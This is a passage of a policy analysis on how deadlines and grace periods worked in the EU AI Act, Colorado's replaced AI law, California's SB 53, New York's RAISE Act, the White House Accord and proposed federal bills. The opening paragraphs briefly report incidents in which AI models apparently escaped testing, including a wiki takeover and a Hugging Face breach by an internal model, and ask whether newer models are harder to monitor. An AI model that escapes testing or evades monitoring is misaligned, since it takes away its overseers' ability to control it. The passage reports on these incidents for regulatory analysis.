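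On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could have a model withdrawn or recalled. It would normally first hold talks in which the developer can offer binding commitments. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. It later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether newer models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

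By 6 December the AI Office had sent only requests and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Office has not yet fined anyone or ordered a change to a model.

Any case would be legally difficult because the systemic-risk duties start when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal and never released. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts questioned that reading in October.

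The wiki takeover and the Hugging Face breach both happened during the transition year, before fines applied, so a company could argue that it should not be penalised for conduct in that year. The Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued after August, such as a risk assessment that still left out escapes from testing.

### Was the year without fines wasted?

Part of the case for the grace year is timing. Fining a developer in August 2025 for departing from a Code it had first read in July would have been unfair, and few companies would have signed a text that exposed them to fines within weeks. The Commission used part of the year well. In November 2025 it published a template for reporting serious incidents, and it built up enough contact with the leading developers to send its first formal requests quickly. Mätzler calls the Commission's supervision during the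 year "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, so it saw this supervision first-hand but also benefits from a gentle regulator.

The AI Office was less ready. Days before its powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. European governments had likewise left their privacy regulators short of money and staff when the GDPR began to apply. A delay does not help a regulator prepare if it cannot hire. In November, a group of civil society organisations and researchers also complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

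The two readings fit different duties. Testing a model for dangerous abilities was new work without settled methods, and a year of trying it out with the regulator, under a code that most leading developers had signed, was probably more useful than a few early fines would have been. The training-data summary did not need a trial year. The form was final in July 2025 and the duty was clear, but most large developers did not comply until the AI Office could compel them. European chemical firms also filed late, but they did file because they would otherwise have lost the right to sell.

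The Act set the same start date for fines over training-data summaries and risk assessment. Legislators could have let the AI Office fine developers for a missing summary from early 2026, for example six months after the template appeared, and kept the longer grace period for risk assessment. A company would then have had to choose between publishing its sources and paying a fine while its new models were still on sale.

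## High-risk AI rules postponed in the EU and Colorado

In July 2025, European companies failed to get the EU to postpone its rules for general-purpose models. A year later, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. Colorado, the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, replaced that law in May 2026, before any firm had to follow it.

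### What the EU postponed

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover two groups of systems. Stand-alone systems serve purposes listed in the Act, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or assessing loan applications. Embedded systems are safety parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Providers of both must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. Deployers, the firms and public bodies that use the systems, have lighter duties.

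| Type of system | Original date | New date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the new dates. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to governments that were slow to set up supervisors and certification bodies.

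Standards matter because the Act words its duties broadly. For example, a hiring tool must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act gives no error rate. European standards bodies were supposed to supply such details by 2025. A firm that follows a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to comply. Without such a standard, a maker of hiring software can still comply, but it has to choose its own tests, pay lawyers to judge whether they are enough, and perhaps repeat the work when the standard appears. This is hardest for small firms, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to delay enforcement for that reason.

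### The "clock-stop" letter

Governments were discussing a pause before the large companies asked for one. Pinsent Masons reported in July 2025 that the Polish government had drafted ideas for a "stop the clock" law, a type of law the EU had already used to postpone corporate sustainability rules.

On 3 July 2025, executives of European companies wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking for a two-year "clock-stop" before key duties began. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives, while other reports said about 50. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists 46 companies and four associations, which explains the difference. The signatories included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral.

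*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the executives wanted to pause the duties for both general-purpose models, which were a month away, and high-risk systems, which were a year away. They accepted the Act's principles but called the rules unclear and overlapping, and wanted to use the time for "further simplification". In return they offered detailed proposals and help with rewriting the rules, but no early compliance. Mistral signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models within weeks, so it was preparing for the rules while asking for a delay.

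The Commission refused to pause the rules, saying that the deadlines were legally binding, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. But the refusal was less firm than it sounded for the high-risk rules, because Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had already said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause if standards and guidelines were not ready. On 9 July, 52 experts and organisations wrote to oppose any delay, according to the *Open letter* (2025) from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

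### From a conditional date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. In the proposal, the new dates were the latest start dates, and the duties would start earlier if the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available. Stand-alone systems would have six months from that decision to comply and AI inside products twelve, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. If the Commission had made that decision on 1 October 2026, for example, hiring software would have had to comply from 1 April 2027.

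This conditional start limited the delay to what the standards required, but firms could not plan for a date that depended on a future decision. BVDW, a German digital industry association, liked the link to standards but complained of uncertainty and asked for a binding timetable. Company staff do much of the drafting in standards committees, and a start date that moved with the standards would also have given some of them a reason to work slowly.

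The European Parliament and the member states replaced the mechanism with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They chose the Commission's backstop dates, which gave firms certainty and the latest start dates in the proposal. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament and the ministers adopted it in June, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July.

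Between November and July, firms faced an August deadline that was still law but that most people expected to be postponed. In its paper *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main European trade body, asked in February for a separate fast-track law on the dates alone. It wanted legislators to settle the dates first and then consider whether the Act itself needed changing.

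### How much was lobbying?

The executives asked in their letter for a pause in two sets of duties, but only the high-risk duties were postponed. The Commission had a Code of Practice and guidelines for general-purpose models by the end of July 2025, barely in time, but it still had no finished standards for high-risk systems. This suggests that the missing standards mattered more than the companies' request. The comparison is imperfect, however, because postponing a date takes a new law. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, so nobody could have moved the August 2025 date for general-purpose models in July.

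The EU had alternatives to postponing the rules when standards were late. The Act lets the Commission write substitute specifications. Legislators could also have started the duties on time and delayed the fines, as they had for general-purpose models. Pingen reports that the EU's data protection authorities acknowledged the practical problems but suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

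Business groups had good access to the Commission. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence. They found that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. The campaigners also say that officials at one consultation session polled participants on which provisions were too burdensome, and that all but one of the dozen or so participants came from industry. These figures measure access, which is weaker evidence of influence than a change in the text.

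Late standards cannot explain some of the changes to the text. The clearest case is machinery, which the Omnibus took out of the direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society organisations, attributes this change to pressure from industry and the German government. If standards had been the only problem, legislators could have given machine builders more time and kept them under the same rules as everyone else.

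The missing standards probably explain why there was a delay at all, and lobbying explains much of what else changed. The two are hard to separate completely, because the need for an urgent law on the dates gave companies an opportunity to ask for other changes.

### What else changed in the Act

The Commission must list by August 2027 which of the Act's duties existing product laws already cover for products other than machinery, such as medical devices and toys. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people or property.

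A provider whose system is in a listed area may still conclude that the system is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to exempt these providers from registering in a public EU database. Legislators kept the requirement, but these providers no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system.

Some changes made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers of generative AI already on the market before August also had to start marking their output as AI-generated by that date, two months sooner than the Commission had proposed, as Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* shows.

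EDRi calls the Omnibus a rollback of safeguards. Raposo (2026), a law professor who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought time. Which of them is right depends on the firm. A maker of hiring software has nearly the same duties as before, but they start sixteen months later. A machine builder falls under a different regime whose details have not been written yet.

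### A permanent exemption for existing systems

The new dates may matter most because of Article 111(2), which was already in the Act. Under it, a high-risk system placed on the market before the cut-off has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and the Act's outright bans apply to everyone.

The original cut-off was 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. It is now the day the high-risk duties start, which is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, on the natural reading, 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The cut-off for AI inside products has therefore moved by two years, although the start of the duties for those systems moved by only one.

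The exemption covers a whole type and model of system. Under the Omnibus, if one unit is on the market before the cut-off, the provider may keep selling identical units afterwards. A firm that sells its hiring software to one customer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to a thousand more in 2030. This is more generous than the treatment of truck makers, who could not keep building trucks to the old soot limit.

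Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the postponement rewards firms for bringing systems to market early, especially the riskiest ones, which are subject to the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, pointed out that hiring software launched before December 2027 might stay outside its rules indefinitely. EDRi makes the same criticism.

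Nobody has yet measured a rush to launch before the cut-off, which is still twelve months away. The incentive to rush will vary greatly between firms. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article arguing for postponement, puts the initial cost of compliance for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. Those figures may be high, but suppose a vendor would pay €400,000 at the start and €100,000 a year, and could beat the cut-off by spending €200,000 on a hurried release. If it can sell the same design for five years, the exemption saves €900,000, so the vendor gains €700,000 by rushing. If it must redesign the product after one year, it saves one year's €100,000 and delays the €400,000 by a year, which is worth about €20,000 at 5 per cent interest, so it loses €80,000 by rushing.

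A rush is therefore most likely for software that changes slowly, such as a credit-scoring formula or a control system in a medical device. Vendors that build on large language models often replace the underlying model, so the value of the exemption to them will depend on whether regulators treat that replacement as a significant change in design.

The clause also gives providers a reason not to redesign old systems. A provider that discovers a bias in an exempt system may be able to fix it with a small adjustment and stay exempt, but a thorough redesign would trigger all the duties it had avoided. The US exemption for old chemicals had a similar effect.

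### How ready were firms?

The employment law firm Littler (2025) surveyed more than 400 European employers before the EU agreed the delay. Only 18 per cent said they were very prepared to comply with the AI Act, and 20 per cent were not prepared at all. Three months later Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, reported that 93 per cent of the German companies affected expected compliance to take a fairly or very large effort. Bitkom's members want lighter rules, which may have influenced its result, but the result is consistent with Littler's.

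Ethisphere, which sells benchmarking to corporate ethics and compliance departments, surveyed 134 mostly large organisations in June and July 2026, as the delay became final. Only 11 per cent felt very prepared to answer questions from a regulator, an auditor or their own board about how their ethics and compliance department used AI. Although 85 per cent had a written AI policy, which is easy to produce, only 15 per cent required staff to document work done with AI, the kind of record a regulator would ask for.

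Littler asked employers about the whole Act, whereas Ethisphere asked one department about its own tools, so the drop from 18 to 11 per cent is not evidence that firms relaxed. Ethisphere also found that only 2 per cent of respondents named regulatory uncertainty as the main obstacle to responsible use of AI. Respondents worried more about wrong answers and leaks of confidential data, which a later deadline does not fix.

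In *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January that the proposed delay alone was slowing companies' spending on compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. Bertuzzi also quoted experts who thought early movers would keep an advantage. Other parts of the Act still gave compliance staff work to do. In *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, Clancy (2026) noted that banks welcomed the delay but still had to tell customers from August when they were talking to a chatbot.

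Most of the money spent by firms that prepared early was not wasted. They still need to classify systems by risk, write documentation and set up controls, according to 150sec's *EU's AI Omnibus signals shift from regulation to deployment*. A firm that spent €6 million to be ready in August 2026 has lost about €0.4 million in interest, at 5 per cent, by paying sixteen months too soon. Machine builders may have lost more, because they prepared for rules that no longer apply to them directly.

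For prepared firms, competition is probably the larger cost. A vendor that launched a compliant hiring system in July 2026 will compete with rivals that launch cheaper, untested ones in 2027 and never have to comply. On cost alone, the vendor would have been better off if the EU had kept the old date, yet prepared firms were little heard in the debate. They may have expected customers to pay more for a compliant product, or there may have been few of them.

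### Colorado's first law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 with reservations, and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. The Act required companies that developed or used high-risk AI to take reasonable care and carry out regular impact assessments. It covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and education.

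Firms had a very clear sign that the rule might change, which made waiting more attractive than preparing early, as in the opening example.

The 2025 session ended without agreement. Polis called a special session that summer, but legislators could agree only to move the Act's start date to 30 June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). That autumn, Polis convened a working group that included legislators and staff from his office and the attorney general's. Technology companies kept warning that the Act would drive firms out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

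In April 2026 xAI sued to overturn the Act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge ordered the state not to enforce the Act. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement bill that drew on the working group's recommendations, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. The bill passed with bipartisan support, and Polis signed it on 14 May, CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported.

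The court order may explain why the bill passed so easily, but it came too late to explain the new law's contents, since the working group had started months earlier. In 2025, supporters of the original Act could reject any compromise because the Act would apply as written if talks failed. They accepted a five-month delay and kept the text unchanged. Once a court had blocked the Act, rejecting a compromise no longer protected it.

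### The replacement

Colorado's new law removed the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and must keep records. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers also gained protection from liability for uses they had not intended, marketed or agreed to, according to the comparison of the two laws in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators had removed many important safety and testing requirements.

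Colorado's new law is due to apply on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Installing a system in December 2026 therefore doesn't exempt the decisions a company makes with it from January. The EU could have avoided most of the fear that firms would rush to install systems before its start date by writing its own rules this way, at least for deployers. This would have raised costs for firms that already rely on older systems.

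With the date fixed, business groups turned to the detailed rules. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules. Failing that, it suggested a grace period or staged start dates, with the most important duties, such as meaningful human review of decisions, coming first.

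Attorney General Weiser kept the January date but said his office would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that the promise does not bind him and that nobody has defined those words. The Chamber has a point, because companies cannot rely on an informal promise the way developers could rely on the year without fines that the EU wrote into its law. But an informal promise lets the attorney general act at once against a company that deliberately ignores the law.

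Banks and technology firms also complained about the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. The rules were still in draft less than ten weeks before they were due to apply. Enforcement also depends on the xAI case, in which the suspension was still in place in October, according to Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

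*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws singled out the ban on algorithmic discrimination in Colorado's repealed Act, two months after the state had dropped it.

### Who gained from the extra time

| | European Union | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who sought changes | Large companies, trade bodies, some governments | The governor, technology companies, business groups |
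| What they offered | Proposals for simpler rules | A narrower law that kept notices and records |
| Total delay | 12 or 16 months | 11 months |
| Effect on the main duties | Mostly kept, except for machinery | Duty of care and impact assessments dropped |
| Systems already in use | Exempt unless the design changes significantly | Covered for new decisions |

The rules changed much more during Colorado's delay than during the EU's, although Colorado's was shorter. Colorado's legislators meet every year and can rewrite a law in two weeks once they agree, and the governor had wanted a different law from the beginning. In the EU, the Commission had justified its proposal by saying that standards were late, which made it harder to argue for dropping the duties themselves. California's privacy law survived a similar campaign with its core intact, perhaps because its sponsor could threaten to go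 back to the voters. Nobody in Colorado seems to have been able to make a similar threat.

In Colorado, a firm that did nothing for two years saved the cost of impact assessments that the state ended up not requiring. In the EU, a firm that waited gained sixteen months and perhaps a permanent exemption. EDRi warns that "implementation becomes a de facto second legislative arena" when companies see that complaints before the start date work. Firms can learn that lesson just by comparing their own costs with those of a rival that prepared.

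Makers of medical devices and radio equipment in the EU have some reason to hold back again, because Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* already asks for their products to get the treatment that machinery received. The Omnibus's preamble tells the Commission to have standards and guidance ready early enough that no further delay is necessary. But the Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties apply.

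## Frontier AI laws and commitments in the United States

California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) took effect on schedule, unlike Colorado's first AI law. Developers had about three months' notice. New York is giving them about a year, and one proposal in Congress would give them 18 months. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House had the least time, with four weeks to meet their first deadline after agreeing to it.

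| Measure | Signed | Start | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | About a year |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026, dates agreed 3 December | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | 28 and 59 days |
| SAFE AI Act | Still a draft | Most measures after 18 months | 18 months |

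### What SB 53 requires

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and usually known as SB 53.

The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties (Reason Foundation, *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*). Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model by its release. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

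A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Every quarter, the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the leading developers.

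As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below the computing threshold. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, estimates that efficiency typically doubles every 16 months. At that rate, by September 2028 a developer could use 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold, to match a model trained exactly at the threshold in January 2026, and the law would not cover the new model. A state department recommends changes to the threshold each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

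The reporting requirement for new models did not cover a model released in December 2025. This exemption, like the EU's for older models, was of little benefit to developers that soon release new models.

### How much was new?

Most large developers already had the kind of document SB 53 requires. By December 2025, twelve companies had published voluntary policies on severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The first policies date from September 2023, two years before Newsom signed the law.

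Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, day 81 of the 94 before the law took effect. It was the first major developer to set out its plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the bill, so it had more reason than most to comply early and in public. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI adopted the same arrangement in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect, according to the news site TensorFeed. Until then it had its older Preparedness Framework. An existing document can satisfy the law if it has the required contents.

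The main change is that SB 53 now requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Before 2026, a developer could ignore or withdraw a voluntary policy without legal consequences. The requirement achieves less when a developer keeps both documents, because it can put the minimum in the framework and its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which it can still revise freely.

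The frameworks have become fuller, though not necessarily stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. It judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, but outsiders can check these gaps in the published texts. Because the EU's dates fell in the same period, the updates cannot be attributed to California alone.

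Three months was enough time to prepare because California's law required little that was new. Legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers have to disclose only whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS found that the bills that became law across the states mostly followed what companies already did. Illinois is an exception, as it has since enacted a frontier AI law that requires outside evaluation.

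Incident reports are the part of SB 53 most likely to give the public new information, but the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised summaries of them until 2027, a year after developers had to begin reporting.

### New York's longer wait

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The Senate passed the amending bill by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

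The amendments moved New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's law. The earlier text defined the developers it covered by computing power and training cost, and it applied to some models that cost as little as $5 million to build. The new text uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, so a start-up that spends $300 million on training but sells very little is exempt from the duties of a large developer. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The start date moved to 1 January 2027, less than four weeks away.

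New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the law creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers therefore know the law's text but not what rules the office may add.

Companies did much of their lobbying before Hochul signed the bill. Meta opposed it through three industry groups, Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). CSIS records "fierce opposition" to an early version's requirement for outside audits, which legislators dropped before the governor signed. Opponents had six more months to lobby between the legislature's vote and her signature, whereas in California Newsom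 signed SB 53 within weeks.

The extra year probably did little for the largest developers, because the amended law requires nearly the same documents they already publish for California. The delay may help companies whose revenue has only just passed $500 million. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that passed that threshold in 2026 first becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law starts.

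### The campaign to override state laws

While companies prepared for the state laws, some also worked to have the federal government override them. Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption, but this takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and a president cannot do it by order. Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to pre-empt state AI laws since 2025.

| Date | Federal step | State laws at the time |
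|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI rules, dropped from a budget bill | RAISE had just passed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws | SB 53 three weeks from its start |
| March 2026 | White House asks Congress to override burdensome state AI laws | New York amends RAISE |
| 4 June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | RAISE seven months from its start |
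| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, which would override some state laws | RAISE under three months from its start |

The overlap in dates is weak evidence that anyone targeted the transition periods, because some state law was nearly always waiting to start. The December order is the most likely exception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order told agencies to act against laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also set up a task force to sue states and threatened their federal funding. SB 53 still took effect on time, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order.

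Industry investors and executives supplied much of the campaign's money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants one national standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state Assembly. Meta lobbied directly for federal law to override state laws, arguing that differing state rules would make compliance hard. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

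Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the June draft. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and in return required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected it within days. A safety group also complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

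In mid-September a coalition ranging from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and for federal rules that states could add to (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By then House committees had approved eleven AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

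Anthropic's position shows that a firm can support a state law, prepare for it and still want a federal law that replaces parts of it. Politico obtained Anthropic's draft federal bill in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Registered outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that these provisions would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic said the draft set out policies it had promoted openly since June.

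### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies promised as internal controls on models, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

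The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures. The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

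| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies can easily meet the December deadlines. All six were among the twelve with published safety policies a year earlier, so forming a team may involve little more than naming people who already do the work. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also had agreements to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, so they had some practice giving outsiders access. The companies need only sign a contract with an auditor by 31 December, and Stan notes that the auditors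 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the steps is a bigger problem than the speed. Auditors compare a company's conduct with a standard, but the standards are not due until a month after the auditors are hired. In January the auditors can study the company's systems and plan their tests. They could also help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work later. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator's objectivity is questionable if it helped design the controls, and points out that the Accord does not define independence or state who may act as an auditor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the Accord's text does omit both points.

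Once controls are in place, testing whether they work takes more time. Data security auditors commonly examine at least three months of records before they report that a control works in practice. If a company finishes its standards on 31 January and its auditor wants three months of evidence, the auditor can finish collecting it at the end of April and report in perhaps May or June. The board committee that hopes to meet by 31 January will have the new standards but no test results.

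Hiring auditors first lets them object to an untestable control before the company builds it, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired them. But a company could meet every date with a narrow audit that starts in spring and has no end date. A deadline for the first audit report, with a requirement to publish the audit's scope, would be harder to meet with a token audit.

### Three bills in Congress

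Three proposals before Congress would replace voluntary promises with law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in when the checks happen.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release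 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of the three would override stricter state laws. Trahan had co-sponsored the three-year freeze in June, so this is a change in what Congress is willing to consider. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version.

The SAFE AI Act has the clearest timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay "a very, very long wait" at the current pace of AI. In June 2025, 18 months before they wrote, OpenAI had just released o3-pro and Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available. Both companies have since replaced those models several times.

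As with chip exports, a company can obey an order to stop immediately, but the government needs time to recruit evaluators and write standards. The government has already used export law to issue such an order. CSIS describes a directive of 12 June 2026 that blocked foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. During the 18 months, however, the Secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies to warn of a dangerous model, and would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, the incident reports that California and New York require, or the companies themselves. The emergency power would be more useful if the evaluators started before the full standards took effect, since they could begin by observing.

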